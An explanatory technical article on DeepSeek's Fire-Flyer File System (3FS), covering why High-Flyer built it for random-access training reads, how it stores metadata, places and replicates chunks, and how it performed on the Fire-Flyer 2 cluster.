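# DeepSeek's Fire-Flyer File System (3FS)

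## Why High-Flyer built its own file system in 2019

The Fire-Flyer File System, or 3FS, is software that combines the solid-state drives of many servers into one shared store, from which a computing cluster reads data to train AI models. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using computer models, designed it for its own use. DeepSeek, the AI company that grew out of the fund, released the code on 28 February 2025.

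Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer in 2015, according to Fortune (2025), though Pekingnology's *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020* gives 2016. Baptista, reporting for Reuters, put the portfolio that the fund built with AI models at 100 billion yuan, about $13.8 billion. Liang started DeepSeek as a separate company only in 2023 because, as he explained that year in an interview with 暗涌Waves, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, large language models had no direct connection with finance. In 2019, therefore, 3FS had to supply data for whatever models the trading firm trained, rather than for a chatbot.

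### Drives, networks and the page cache

A parallel file system spreads files over many servers, so that many machines can read and write them at once as if on one disk. In *An Intro to DeepSeek's Distributed File System*, maknee gives the example of a file stored in pieces on ten machines, which a program still opens at one ordinary path, /3fs/stage/notes.txt.

3FS relies on two kinds of hardware, NVMe SSDs and RDMA network cards. An NVMe SSD is a solid-state drive attached directly to a server's fast internal bus. Because it has no moving parts, it handles scattered reads far better than a spinning disk. *Analyzing and Mitigating Data Stalls in DNN Training* (Mohan, Phanishayee and colleagues, 2020) reports that even a slower type of SSD delivered 530 MB/s of random reads on the Microsoft servers used for its tests, compared with 15 to 50 MB/s for the hard disk. RDMA (remote direct memory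 access) lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor in the copy. Together, the two technologies bring a remote drive much closer to the speed of a local one.

A program reads files from a drive through the operating system. Linux normally keeps recently read file data in spare memory, called the page cache, in case a program needs it again. When a program reads a file from front to back, Linux also loads the next part early, which is called read-ahead. A program can skip both with direct I/O, which moves data directly between the drive and the program's own memory.

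The page cache makes most software much faster with no extra effort. Training is an exception because of the order in which it reads data. A training job goes through its dataset in passes, or epochs. According to Mohan and colleagues, each pass usually uses every sample exactly once, in a new random order, and relaxing these rules slows the model's learning. So once the job has read a sample, it does not need that sample again until the next pass.

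### A worked example

In the comments on Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek brings disruption to AI-optimized parallel file systems*, readers disagreed about how well a server with 1 TB of memory free for caching could cache a 10 TB dataset. One expected 10% of reads to find their data in memory, since a tenth of the dataset fits there. Another expected almost none to, but was describing a different cache.

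Suppose first that the cache always discards whatever has gone unread for longest, a rule known as LRU (least recently used). Let *c* be the share of the dataset that fits in memory. Say the job read some sample a fraction *p* of the way through the last pass and reaches it again a fraction *q* of the way through this one. In between, it has read everything that came after *p* in the old order and everything before *q* in the new one. The share of the dataset that it has not touched in that interval is *p*(1 − *q*), and the sample is still in memory only if the touched share, 1 − *p*(1 − *q*), is smaller than *c*. Since *p* and *q* are random and independent, the chance of a hit works out as

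*c* + (1 − *c*) ln(1 − *c*).

For *c* = 0.1 that is about 0.005. A terabyte of the server's memory supplies the data for only one read in two hundred, so the job still fetches 9.95 TB of its 10 TB on every pass.

A cache that fills once and never discards anything does reach a 10% hit rate, because its samples stay cached until they are read. Mohan and colleagues built such a cache. Even this best case leaves 9 TB to fetch, so a job limited only by storage runs at most 11% faster.

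Linux caches data using a variant of LRU. With 35% of a dataset in memory, Mohan and colleagues measured a hit rate of 15%, between the 7% given by the formula and the ideal of 35%. The other 85% of the data came from the drive on each pass. Under those conditions, nine image and audio models spent between 10% and 70% of each pass waiting for data.

Adding servers makes caching less effective, because each pass over the dataset reassigns the samples at random and a server's cache fills with samples that now go to other servers. *Quantifying and Improving Performance of Distributed Deep Learning with Cloud Storage (2021)* reports that on three servers with unlimited caches, 66% of reads still missed in the second pass, which matches the two-in-three chance that a sample had gone to a different server in the first. Later passes would miss less often as the caches filled, but only if each server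 had room for the whole dataset.

Read-ahead does not help either. The bytes that follow a sample in the file belong to another sample. Because the job reads samples in random order, it may not need that one for hours, so loading it early wastes drive time.

The training program sets the order in which a language model sees its data, and a read cache changes only where the bytes come from. The Tom's Hardware article therefore goes too far when it suggests that a read cache might harm a model by making it see the same data in the same order.

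### What High-Flyer did about it

High-Flyer explained its reasoning in a Chinese-language post on its blog. The file system had to read training samples in bulk and at random, and the data would not be needed again soon, so neither caching nor read-ahead could help. High-Flyer considered the page cache harmful because it took up memory that the training job could have used, so it switched the cache off and read only with direct I/O.

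The reads are also asynchronous, so a program can submit many requests at once and collect each result when it is ready. An SSD needs many requests pending at once to reach full speed. Asynchronous reads also avoid frequent switching between the program and the operating system's kernel, according to Instant Consumer Technology Team's *How 3FS Revolutionizes AI Storage with High‑Throughput Distributed Filesystem*, an account by engineers who deployed 3FS.

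Direct I/O requires aligned reads. The position in the file, the length of the read and the address in memory must all be multiples of a fixed block size, often 4,096 bytes, and samples rarely fit those boundaries. Say a sample of 100,000 bytes starts at byte 1,000,001. The nearest aligned read that covers it starts at byte 999,424 and runs for 102,400 bytes. The 2.4% of extra data hardly matters, but a user who handled alignment alone would have to read the larger span into a temporary buffer and then copy each sample out of it. High-Flyer handled alignment inside the file system, so users avoided both the extra copy and the bookkeeping.

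Small files were still a problem. An image dataset can consist of millions of them, and opening each one requires a lookup before any data can be read. High-Flyer addressed this with FFRecord, a format that packs many samples into a few large files. In *在 MM 系列框架上使用 FFRecord*, a post on the firm's blog, 小杞 (2022) writes that FFRecord allows random and batch reads, while TFRecord, the packed format of Google's TensorFlow software, is meant for sequential reading.

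According to HFAiLab, the High-Flyer AI lab that developed the format, a file starts with a 4-byte checksum and an 8-byte count of the samples. It then lists a 4-byte checksum and an 8-byte position for each sample, followed by the samples. For a million samples, this index takes 12 MB, small enough to keep in memory. To fetch sample 734,211, a program looks up its position, makes one read and verifies the checksum. ByteDance Cloud Native's *Inside DeepSeek 3FS* also describes the format's purpose as reducing the number of file opens.

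Packing alone does not make the page cache effective. When Mohan and colleagues ran TensorFlow with TFRecord files and half of the dataset in memory, 91% of reads missed the cache. LRU handles long sequential scans especially badly because it tends to discard each stretch of data shortly before the next scan reaches it.

### What the 2019 date covers

The blog post is the best evidence for dating the design of 3FS to 2019, but when it was first used is less certain. Tom's Hardware writes that DeepSeek has run 3FS "since at least 2019" but names no source, and DeepSeek did not exist then, so the user must have been High-Flyer. DeepSeek's own paper, *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024), describes 3FS in use on Fire-Flyer 2, a cluster that High-Flyer built in 2021 after experiments with a smaller predecessor. Some version of 3FS probably ran before that cluster, but it is unclear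 how large it was or how closely it resembled the later system.

### Shuffling in advance

Instead of building a file system for random reads, many engineers shuffle the dataset once, write it out in that order and read it from front to back. Read-ahead works again, and cheap disks or an object store (simpler storage that handles whole files) are sufficient. But every pass sees the same order unless someone rewrites the whole dataset between passes or accepts a partial shuffle, such as mixing the order of large blocks. DeepSeek's *Fire-Flyer File System*, the introduction that accompanies the code, presents it as a benefit that fast random access removes the need to shuffle or prefetch the data.

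The argument for High-Flyer's use of random access is that storing pre-shuffled training samples would take far more space than storing the original trading data. A price history is one long series, each training sample is a window cut from it, and neighbouring windows overlap almost entirely. A series of a million time steps contains 999,001 possible windows of 1,000 steps. Writing them all out in shuffled order would store nearly a billion steps, about a thousand times the original, so a 10 GB series would become about 10 TB. With random access, the firm stores the series once and reads each window directly from it.

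I would not rely on the factor of a thousand, since taking a window only at every hundredth step reduces it to ten. A 10 GB series also fits in the memory of any training server, so the file system hardly matters. A loader could also read a long stretch in sequence and cut many windows from it in memory, though the samples in each batch would then resemble one another. The argument is strong when the series is too large for memory, the windows overlap heavily, and the model needs well-mixed batches. A fund that trains on detailed market records could plausibly be in that position.

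### How far the argument carries to language models

The argument that caching doesn't help holds for language models, because the largest ones are trained on each piece of text about once, which leaves a cache nothing to reuse. The argument for speed is weaker, because the amount of text is tiny relative to the computation done on it.

Lockwood (2025), in *LLM training without a parallel file system*, calculates how quickly training Meta's Llama 3 405B consumed data. Its 15.6 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) come to about 60 TB, which 16,000 GPUs consumed over 54 days. That is an average of 13 MB/s for the entire cluster, less than the hard disk in Mohan and colleagues' test could deliver. But their image models, running on a single server with eight GPUs, could consume data faster than an SSD supplied it at 530 MB/s. Lockwood advises copying the text onto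 SSDs inside the GPU servers before training starts, and three servers could hold all of it. Mohan and colleagues had earlier found the same difference between text and images. The two language models they tested used text that was shuffled once in advance, and they never waited for data.

Training also writes checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's parameters and of the optimizer state, the running values used to adjust them. After a crash, the job resumes from the last checkpoint. Lockwood estimates that a checkpoint takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or about 6.5 TB for a model with 405 billion parameters, regardless of how many GPUs train it. He argues that this doesn't require exceptional shared storage if servers first save checkpoints to memory and to each other's SSDs, then copy them to shared storage more slowly. Writing a 500 GB checkpoint every ten minutes requires about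 1 GB/s. Lockwood, by then at the storage company VAST Data, later studied 85,000 checkpoints and found that vendors often overstate what training requires in their recommendations (*LLM training in practice*, 2025).

Meta still used a large shared file system. According to lecture slides from Princeton, it trained Llama 3 using Tectonic, its distributed file system, with 240 petabytes of SSD storage on 7,500 servers. That is 4,000 times the size of the training text, so Meta can hardly have needed that much storage for the text. Checkpoints partly explain the capacity, and a shared system also means researchers don't have to track which server holds which data.

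3FS is also used after a model is put into service. To produce each new token, a language model needs key and value vectors computed from all the earlier tokens, and a KV cache stores these vectors so the model does not have to recompute them. DeepSeek now lists both checkpoints and KV caches among the uses of 3FS. Huawei's Kunpeng documentation still says that 3FS is used only to read samples in bulk during training, which fits the 2019 design better than the present system.

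### Building or adopting

High-Flyer could have used an existing file system, such as Lustre, the long-standing choice of supercomputing centres, or Ceph, which offered open-source storage for general use on ordinary servers. An and colleagues call 3FS "akin to" WekaFS, DAOS and BeeGFS, but justify a separate design by its focus on getting the full speed out of NVMe SSDs and RDMA networks. This is a difference of emphasis, since WekaFS and DAOS also target fast flash. Adopting one of them would have given High-Flyer features and fixes that others had already developed. Building its own system let High-Flyer leave out whatever its one main workload did not need, but it also had to find and fix every fault itself. An and colleagues considered the expense acceptable because several dozen in-house developers wrote the software for the whole Fire-Flyer 2 cluster at a fraction of the cost of its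 GPU servers.

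## How 3FS stores, copies and serves data

3FS, which High-Flyer's developers wrote, has four parts: a cluster manager, a metadata service, a storage service and a client. An and colleagues outline them in the 2024 paper. The design notes that DeepSeek released with the code give more detail, and a blog post titled *3FS* describes and analyses that design.

The cluster manager tracks which machines are running. Metadata and storage servers send it regular heartbeats, short messages that confirm they are still up, and every server and client polls it for the current configuration. Several managers run at once, one of them as the primary, and another takes over if the primary fails.

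The metadata service handles file names, directories, sizes and locations. The storage service runs on every storage server and reads and writes that server's SSDs. The client runs on the machines that use the data. It gets a file's location from the metadata service, then transfers the contents directly to or from the storage servers. The client can reach any storage server over the RDMA network, so a program doesn't need to run near its data.

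### Finding a file

3FS stores all its metadata in FoundationDB, a database that spreads sorted key-value pairs over many machines. FoundationDB supports transactions, groups of reads and writes that take effect completely or not at all. 3FS uses two tables. The inode table has one record, or inode, for each file or directory, with its permissions, size and layout. The directory-entry table links each name to an inode number.

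Yang and Li (2025), in *Fire-Flyer File System (3FS)*, trace the lookup of /a/b/foo.txt, starting from the root directory, which is number 0:

1. The key "DENT", 0, "a" leads to directory number 1.
2. The key "DENT", 1, "b" leads to directory number 2.
3. The key "DENT", 2, "foo.txt" leads to file number 4.
4. The key "INOD", 4 leads to the file's inode.

Entries from the same directory have keys with the same prefix, so they lie next to each other and the service can list a directory in one scan. Inodes, by contrast, are scattered to spread the load when a program creates many files in a row. 3FS writes inode numbers with the least significant byte first, so numbers 1,000 and 1,001 differ in their first byte and end up far apart in the sorted order. Yang and Li point out that a directory entry contains only the inode number, so a listing that also shows sizes and permissions needs a separate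 lookup for every file.

Transactions matter most when two users change the directory tree at once. For example, one might move /a into /b while the other moves /b into /a. Either move is legal alone, but together they would leave the two directories inside each other, cut off from the root. The metadata service makes each move a transaction that checks for such loops. If the two conflict, FoundationDB accepts one and rejects the other. The service then retries the rejected move, finds the loop and refuses. Transactions also slow the service. Yang and Li warn that even creating or deleting a file can involve keys on several database machines, which adds considerable overhead.

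The metadata servers keep all their lasting data in FoundationDB and hold no state of their own. Any of them can therefore serve any client, and when one crashes, the others can take over without recovering anything from it. Engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, studied the code in 2025 and named ZooKeeper and etcd as the systems used to choose the primary cluster manager. *3FS* describes a design in which FoundationDB also holds the manager's configuration, which leaves only one such system to maintain.

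3FS lets a file's recorded length lag while the file is being written, because keeping it current would require a database transaction for every write that extends the file. Every five seconds, clients report the furthest position they have written. The metadata service works out the precise length when a program closes the file or asks for its data to be saved. A program that writes 1 GiB per second can therefore be about 5 GiB ahead of the recorded length. In *DeepSeek 3FS vs. JuiceFS*, Liu (2025) counts this delay against 3FS. Liu works on JuiceFS, a competing file system that updates the length after each successful upload. The delay would cause problems for a program that reads a log as it grows, but it would hardly affect a training job, whose dataset is already complete.

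3FS also records in FoundationDB every file that is open for writing. If someone deletes one of these files, 3FS delays the deletion until the writer closes it. If the writer disconnects without closing the file, the metadata service starts the final synchronisation itself, according to maknee. 3FS doesn't record files that are open only for reading. This saves a database write each time a training job opens a file, but 3FS therefore doesn't delay deletions for readers.

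### Placing the chunks

3FS splits each file into chunks of equal size. It divides each SSD into several logical storage targets and groups targets on different SSDs into chains. Every target in a chain stores the same chunks. A chain table lists the chains in order. For each new file, the metadata service picks a starting point in the table and a stripe size *k*, and 3FS assigns the file's chunks in turn to the next *k* chains.

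In Liu's example with a stripe size of 3, the first file uses chains 0, 1 and 2, and the second uses chains 1, 2 and 3. For each file, 3FS shuffles the three chains, so the second file might use them in the order 1, 3, 2.

Suppose this second file has chunks of 4 MiB (4,194,304 bytes) and a program reads the byte at position 50,000,000. The client divides the position by the chunk size and gets 11.9, so the byte is in chunk 11 (chunks and chains are both numbered from zero). Dividing 11 by 3, the number of chains in the list, leaves a remainder of 2, so the chunk is stored on chain 2, the last in the list. The chunk's identifier combines the file's inode number with the number 11. The client can now send a request to any target in chain 2.

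Once the client has the file's layout and the chain table, it can repeat this calculation for every read without contacting the metadata service. A 1 TB file has about 238,000 chunks of this size, and 3FS needs no separate location record for any of them. However, 3FS can't move a single popular chunk to a less busy chain, because the formula determines where each chunk goes. It relies on large numbers of files and chunks to even out the load.

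### Writing and reading the copies

The copies in a chain must stay identical even though programs keep changing them. 3FS uses a variant of CRAQ (Chain Replication with Apportioned Queries), a method that Terrace and Freedman (2009), in *Object Storage on CRAQ*, designed for data that programs read much more often than they write. An and colleagues describe two copies of each chunk on Fire-Flyer 2, while the examples in the design notes use three. With three copies, the first target in the chain is the head and the last is the tail. A write to a chunk whose current version is 7 proceeds as follows:

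1. The client sends a request to the head, without the data. The head's storage service fetches the data from the client's memory by RDMA when it is ready, so a crowd of writers cannot flood it.
2. The head checks that the client has an up-to-date description of the chain and locks the chunk against other writes. It stores the new contents as version 8, marked as pending, and keeps version 7 as the committed version.
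3. The write passes to the middle target, which also stores version 8 as pending, and then to the tail.
4. The tail commits version 8 and sends an acknowledgement back up the chain.
5. The middle target and then the head commit version 8 as the acknowledgement reaches them, and the write is complete.

A client can read a settled chunk from any target without coordination because all three copies are the same. Under the older method, chain replication, every read went to the tail. Terrace and Freedman found that sharing reads among all three copies roughly tripled throughput.

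A read that arrives during a write could break strong consistency, the guarantee that a read always returns the latest completed write. Suppose the tail has committed version 8 but the acknowledgement hasn't reached the head yet. If one program read version 8 from the tail and a second program then read version 7 from the head, the file would appear to revert to an older version.

In the original CRAQ, the head queries the tail for the number of its last committed version, then returns that version. 3FS drops this query. A target with both a committed and a pending version returns a special status code instead of data. The client can then wait and try again, or send a "relaxed" read, which returns the pending version at once. A relaxed read gives up the guarantee of strong consistency, because a failure could still undo the write. Liu and maknee both incorrectly describe the query to the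 tail as part of 3FS.

The post *3FS* argues that version queries would make the tail a bottleneck again under heavy writing. Terrace and Freedman's measurements suggest that this problem is modest. Even under heavy writing, CRAQ on three nodes served twice as many reads as chain replication, because a version query is much lighter than a full read. The change in 3FS simplifies the storage servers but makes the client handle any waiting. That suits training data, which programs write once and then only read, and checkpoints, which they normally read only after the writer has finished. It would be a poor fit for a busy database, where a program that needs committed data might have to retry repeatedly while others keep changing the same chunk.

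DeepSeek modelled the replication protocol in P, a language for specifying and checking distributed systems, to verify, for example, that every write eventually completes and that version numbers always increase.

The design that makes reads fast also slows writes. A write has to pass through the copies one after another, so its delay is the sum of the delays along the chain, and the slowest server limits its throughput. Storing three copies also triples the drive bandwidth each write uses. Yang and Li's slides give two estimates of how fast a 180-server cluster can write checkpoints, 1.63 TiB/s and 4.9 TiB/s. The first is a third of the second, probably because only one of them accounts for the three copies. Both are extrapolations from read speed, not measurements.

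Small changes to existing data are especially inefficient. Each SSD stores chunks in blocks of 64 KiB to 64 MiB. When a program overwrites part of a chunk, the storage service writes the whole updated chunk to a new block and then switches to it, so a crash cannot leave the chunk half-changed. Changing 4 KiB in a full 4 MiB chunk therefore requires writing 4 MiB to each of the three drives, 1,024 times as much data as the program changed. Adding data to the end of a chunk avoids this because 3FS appends in place.

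In the usual alternative, one leading server sends the data to all the others at once. This shortens the delay and lets writing continue if one of the other copies fails, but with three copies the leader has to send everything twice. In a chain, no server sends the data more than once, so the network load is even. However, Yang and Li note that in CRAQ the failure of any target blocks writes to its chain, though the remaining copies stay readable. Writing resumes once the cluster manager has rearranged the chain.

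### When a drive fails

When a target fails, the cluster manager moves it to the end of its chain and raises the chain's version number, so storage servers reject requests based on the old arrangement. Reads that would have gone to the failed drive go to the other copies. The extra load on each surviving drive depends on which drives share chains.

Yang and Li use an example with six SSDs, A to F, each with five targets. The 30 targets form ten chains of three. If reads are spread evenly, each chain receives a tenth of them and each target a thirtieth, so each SSD handles five thirtieths, or one sixth.

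The simplest layout has two fixed groups. A, B and C share five chains, and D, E and F share the other five. If A fails, the remaining copies of its chains are all on B and C, so those two split A's sixth of the reads. Each one's share rises from one sixth to one quarter, an increase of 50%, while the load on D, E and F stays the same.

3FS instead mixes the drives so that every pair shares the same number of chains. One such layout is ABC, ABD, ACE, ADF, AEF, BCF, BDE, BEF, CDE and CDF. Here, A belongs to five chains and shares two of them with each of the other five drives. If A fails, those five drives split its sixth of the reads evenly, so each drive's share rises from one sixth to one fifth, an increase of 20%.

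| Share of all reads | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| After A fails, fixed groups | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| After A fails, balanced chains | 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The difference matters most in a busy cluster. With fixed groups, B and C become overloaded if the drives were already running above two thirds of their capacity, but balanced chains raise that limit to five sixths.

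Mathematicians call such an arrangement a balanced incomplete block design. An administrator generates the chain table with a script during installation, as Kunpeng's deployment guide shows. Balancing helps only when a cluster has more servers than copies. It makes no difference in the guide's example, which has three servers and three copies, because every chain has to use all three servers.

Balanced chains also spread the work of restoring the lost copies. *3FS* simulates the failure of one drive out of 96, with 10,000 chunks to restore. With fixed groups, two drives had to supply 5,000 chunks each, but when the chunks' other copies were spread at random over all the drives, the busiest drive supplied only 136.

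A real cluster would probably see a smaller improvement. Kunpeng's example sets a minimum of six targets per drive. With six targets in chains of three, a drive shares chains with at most 12 others. Each of those 12 would supply about 833 chunks, one-sixth as many as with fixed groups. A drive would need at least 48 targets to share chains with all 95 others.

A rebuild can take longer than the few minutes the post suggests, because all the chunks have to go back onto the repaired or replacement drive, and its write speed limits how fast that can happen. At 4 GB/s, refilling a full 15.36 TB drive in Fire-Flyer 2 would take 64 minutes.

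When a drive returns with its data intact, the storage service compares version numbers and copies only the chunks that differ, though it copies each of those in full. Liu contrasts this with Ceph, which keeps logs of recent changes to help bring a copy up to date. 3FS's method moves more data but avoids a good deal of complicated code.

### Two ways for programs to read

Most programs reach 3FS through FUSE, a Linux mechanism that lets an ordinary program act as a file system. The 3FS client is such a program and runs in the background on each machine. When a training job reads a file, its request goes to the Linux kernel, which queues it for the client. The client fetches the data over the network and hands it to the kernel, which passes it to the job. Any program that works with ordinary files can use 3FS this way without modification.

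The extra steps slow a read of several megabytes only a little, but they slow a small one a lot. According to the design notes, FUSE reaches its limit at about 400,000 4 KiB reads per second on one machine, because of the copying and because threads compete for a lock on the shared queue. That is 1.6 GB/s, about a fifteenth of the 25 GB/s that a 200 Gbit/s network card can carry.

DeepSeek kept the client outside the kernel because kernel code is harder to debug and upgrade, although a file system inside the kernel would avoid the detour. To speed up access to file contents, DeepSeek added a second route called USRBIO, modeled on io_uring, a Linux interface for asynchronous reads and writes.

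A program that uses USRBIO first sets up memory that it shares with the client, which registers this memory with the RDMA network card. The program also creates a ring, a circular queue in shared memory. To read, it places a batch of requests in the ring and signals the client, which forwards them to the storage servers. Each server reads its SSD with direct I/O and, once the client has given permission to send, writes the data by RDMA straight into the registered memory. The client then marks the request as complete in the ring. The file contents never pass through the kernel, and neither the client nor the program has to copy them. A program with many threads can use several rings, so the threads don't have to compete for one queue.

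But, as Liu points out, developers have to change their programs to use this interface. The change is fairly limited, since a program can still open files and list directories through FUSE and needs USRBIO only to read and write file contents. High-Flyer and DeepSeek write their own data loaders, so one modified loader could serve many of their training jobs. Unmodified software can use only FUSE, and it may also need functions that 3FS lacks. Liu's comparison from April 2025 lists file locks and reserving disk space in advance among the functions that JuiceFS supported and 3FS did not.

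## 3FS in the Fire-Flyer 2 cluster, 2021 to 2024

High-Flyer wrote much of the software for Fire-Flyer 2 itself, so it could buy cheaper hardware and use that software to recover some of the lost performance.

### Hardware and price

High-Flyer bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs as PCIe cards, which plug into standard slots. Nvidia's own server, the DGX-A100, uses the A100's other form, SXM modules, which sit together on a board that connects all eight GPUs at high speed. According to An and colleagues, each of High-Flyer's roughly 1,250 GPU servers held eight A100s, 512 GB of memory and one 200 Gbit/s InfiniBand network card. A DGX-A100 has four times the memory and nine network cards.

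One such network card carries 25 GB/s, or about 3 GB/s per GPU. It had to handle both traffic between servers and all reads from 3FS. High-Flyer judged this sufficient in 2021, when many popular models had fewer than a billion parameters. Once it began training large language models, it added NVLink bridges, which connect the GPUs within a server in pairs at 600 GB/s.

The 180 storage servers each had 16 NVMe SSDs of 15.36 TB and two 200 Gbit/s network cards. Together the 2,880 SSDs could hold 44.2 PB, or 22.1 PB of files when 3FS kept two copies of each. The paper gives the usable space as "over 20PiB", which is slightly too high, since 22.1 PB is 19.6 PiB.

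An and colleagues compare the cluster with a hypothetical one of the same size built from DGX-A100 servers. Prices are in relative units.

| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication per GPU (FP16, TFLOPS) | 220 | 263 |
| Power per GPU server (watts) | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Price of GPU servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Price of network | 350 | 4,000 |
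| Total price | 11,600 | 23,000 |

Fire-Flyer 2 had a little over 80% of the computing speed for half the price, and its GPU servers drew 60% of the power. High-Flyer got about 1.6 times as much computation for its money. The speed figure comes from a benchmark of matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, not from training the same model on both clusters.

An and colleagues give cost as the reason for the cluster's design. The low-cost design was not a response to US export controls, because High-Flyer built the cluster in 2021 and the controls that covered the A100 came in October 2022.

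Export controls did shape DeepSeek's next large cluster. It used the H800, a version of the H100 whose NVLink bandwidth Nvidia had cut from 900 to 400 GB/s to comply with the rules. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the cluster's network design could support 16,384 GPUs, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" limited the cluster to just over 2,000.

### One network for storage and training

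Fire-Flyer 2 used one network for both storage and traffic between GPUs, while many clusters use a separate network for each. As a result, it did not need a second network card in every GPU server or a second set of switches.

The network had two zones, each with about 600 GPU servers. Within a zone, the servers connected to 40 leaf switches, and 20 spine switches connected the leaf switches to each other. This layout, called a fat-tree, had enough links for any half of the servers to exchange data with the other half at full speed. Every storage server had one network card in each zone, so all the GPUs could reach the same files.

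However, file reads could now delay training. After each step, the GPUs in a job combine their gradients, the corrections to the model that each computed from its share of the data. If one server's gradients arrive late, the whole job may wait.

3FS made such delays likely because it spreads files over many drives. A client that requests a batch of samples may receive data from dozens of storage servers at once. Each server can send 25 GB/s into the client's zone, but the client can receive only 25 GB/s in total, so ten servers sending at full speed would send ten times what it can receive.

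Network engineers call this incast. On ordinary Ethernet, the switch runs out of buffer space and drops packets. Phanishayee, Krevat and colleagues describe how a client's read speed then falls far below its link's capacity. InfiniBand avoids dropping packets by making a sender wait until the next switch has room. The queue therefore backs up into the network, where it can also block data headed for servers that are not busy, a problem known as head-of-line blocking.

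For its solution, request-to-send control, the 3FS paper cites a Microsoft storage system that Nightingale, Elson and colleagues (2012), in *Flat Datacenter Storage*, had described. In 3FS, a read works like this:

1. The client sends its read requests to the storage servers.
2. Each server reads the data from its SSD into its own memory.
3. The server asks the client for permission to send.
4. The client gives permission to only a limited number of servers at a time.
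5. A server with permission writes the data into the client's memory by RDMA, then sends a short message to say that the transfer is complete.

If 100 servers each have a 4 MiB chunk ready for one client, the client needs about 17 milliseconds to receive all 419 MB, with or without this control. With it, the chunks wait in the storage servers' memory instead of in the switches, so they don't hold up other traffic. It makes sense for the client to decide which servers send because a fat-tree has plenty of capacity in the middle, and congestion occurs mainly on the last link, to the receiver.

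An and colleagues acknowledge that asking permission lengthens each read, but they don't say by how much. On newer InfiniBand hardware, Zhao and colleagues measured 3.7 microseconds for a small message between servers on different leaf switches. At that speed, a request and its answer would take about 7.4 microseconds. Sending a 4 MiB chunk at 25 GB/s takes 168 microseconds, so the exchange would add about 4% to the transfer time. Sending 4 KiB takes only 0.16 microseconds, far less than the exchange itself.

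A client can hide this delay by keeping many requests pending, so that permission for the next transfer is settled while the current one is still running. Nightingale and colleagues did this in Microsoft's system. A data loader can do the same because the samples it will need are determined in advance, but a program can't if each read depends on the result of the previous one. The method also doesn't remove all the effects of incast. In the Microsoft tests, clients wrote at roughly 90% of their network cards' speed but read at only 74%, because it was hard to keep a card busy while many servers were sending to it.

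Request-to-send control manages 3FS reads but not the other traffic on the network. An and colleagues describe three further measures.

High-Flyer separated four kinds of traffic: 3FS data, messages from its communication library HFReduce, messages from Nvidia's library NCCL, and everything else. InfiniBand can divide a physical link into virtual lanes with separate queues. High-Flyer assigned the kinds of traffic to different lanes and set each lane's share of the link, so that queued file data would not block gradients.

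High-Flyer also used static routing, in which data between two servers always takes the same path. Adaptive routing switches to a less busy path when one fills up, but on Fire-Flyer 2 it spread congestion further, probably because the alternative paths also fill up when the bottleneck is the last link. To keep the fixed paths evenly loaded, High-Flyer distributed the storage servers among the leaf switches. With 180 servers and 40 leaf switches in each zone, each switch had four or five servers.

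The last measure was to turn off DCQCN, the standard congestion control on these network cards. With DCQCN, a switch marks packets when its queue grows, and the sender slows down after being notified. High-Flyer found no settings that suited both HFReduce and 3FS. An and colleagues report that the network stayed free of congestion without DCQCN. This depends on every heavy user of the network avoiding congestion, which is easier to ensure when one organisation writes the file system, the communication library and the job scheduler. A cluster that rents servers to outside customers would take a bigger risk by turning DCQCN off.

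DeepSeek gave its H800 cluster a separate storage network for 3FS instead of the shared network used in Fire-Flyer 2. Each server had eight 400 Gbit/s InfiniBand cards for its eight GPUs and a ninth card, for 400 Gbit/s Ethernet, that connected to the storage network. Zhao and colleagues also recommend adaptive routing and better congestion control for future networks. Fire-Flyer 2 avoided adaptive routing because of incast from storage, and a separate storage network keeps that traffic away from the GPUs. Sharing one network was a way to save money on Fire-Flyer 2, but 3FS does not require it.

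### Checking the read speeds

DeepSeek has published two figures for how fast 3FS read data on 180 storage servers. An and colleagues report 8 TB/s in the 2024 paper. In its release notes, DeepSeek reports about 6.6 TiB/s, or 7.3 TB/s, in a stress test with more than 500 clients while training jobs were also using the network.

The storage servers had 360 network cards at 25 GB/s each, so they could send at most 9 TB/s.

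| | 2024 paper | Release notes |
|---|---|---|
| Total read speed | 8.0 TB/s | 7.3 TB/s |
| Share of network capacity | 89% | 81% |
| Per storage server (network limit 50 GB/s) | 44 GB/s | 40 GB/s |
| Per SSD | 2.8 GB/s | 2.5 GB/s |

Both results are plausible for this hardware, and the network limited throughput, not the drives. Each SSD had a four-lane PCIe 4.0 connection, which carries up to about 7.9 GB/s, so the connections for a server's 16 drives could carry 126 GB/s in total. The network cards could carry only 50 GB/s. To fill them, each drive had to supply 3.1 GB/s, or 40% of its connection's maximum. Drives rarely reach that maximum, but large reads on a good PCIe 4.0 drive run well above 40% of it.

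No other part of the hardware seems to have been a tighter limit. A storage server's memory can move about 205 GB/s. Each byte passes through it twice, once coming in from the SSD and once going out to the network, so sending 44 GB/s takes 88 GB/s of memory bandwidth, less than half of what is available. In the stress test, the 500 clients could together receive 12.5 TB/s, more than the storage servers could send.

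So faster network cards would probably have sped up large reads, while more SSDs would not have. The storage servers in DeepSeek's later 25-server test cluster each had two 400 Gbit/s network cards, which were twice as fast as the cards in Fire-Flyer 2.

Background training jobs may explain the gap of about 0.7 TB/s between the two results. That is a believable amount of traffic, but DeepSeek did not publish a measurement of it, and the two tests may have differed in other ways. Tom's Hardware writes that training added 1.4 TB/s of reads on top of the stress test, a number that appears in neither the paper nor the release notes. It probably comes from subtracting 6.6 TiB/s from 8 TB/s without converting the units.

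The stress test also used large blocks, which are the easiest case for a storage system. It shows that 3FS could use nearly all of the network's bandwidth, but not how many small samples per second the cluster could deliver, even though 3FS was originally designed for scattered reads of samples. The paper doesn't state the block size for its 8 TB/s figure.

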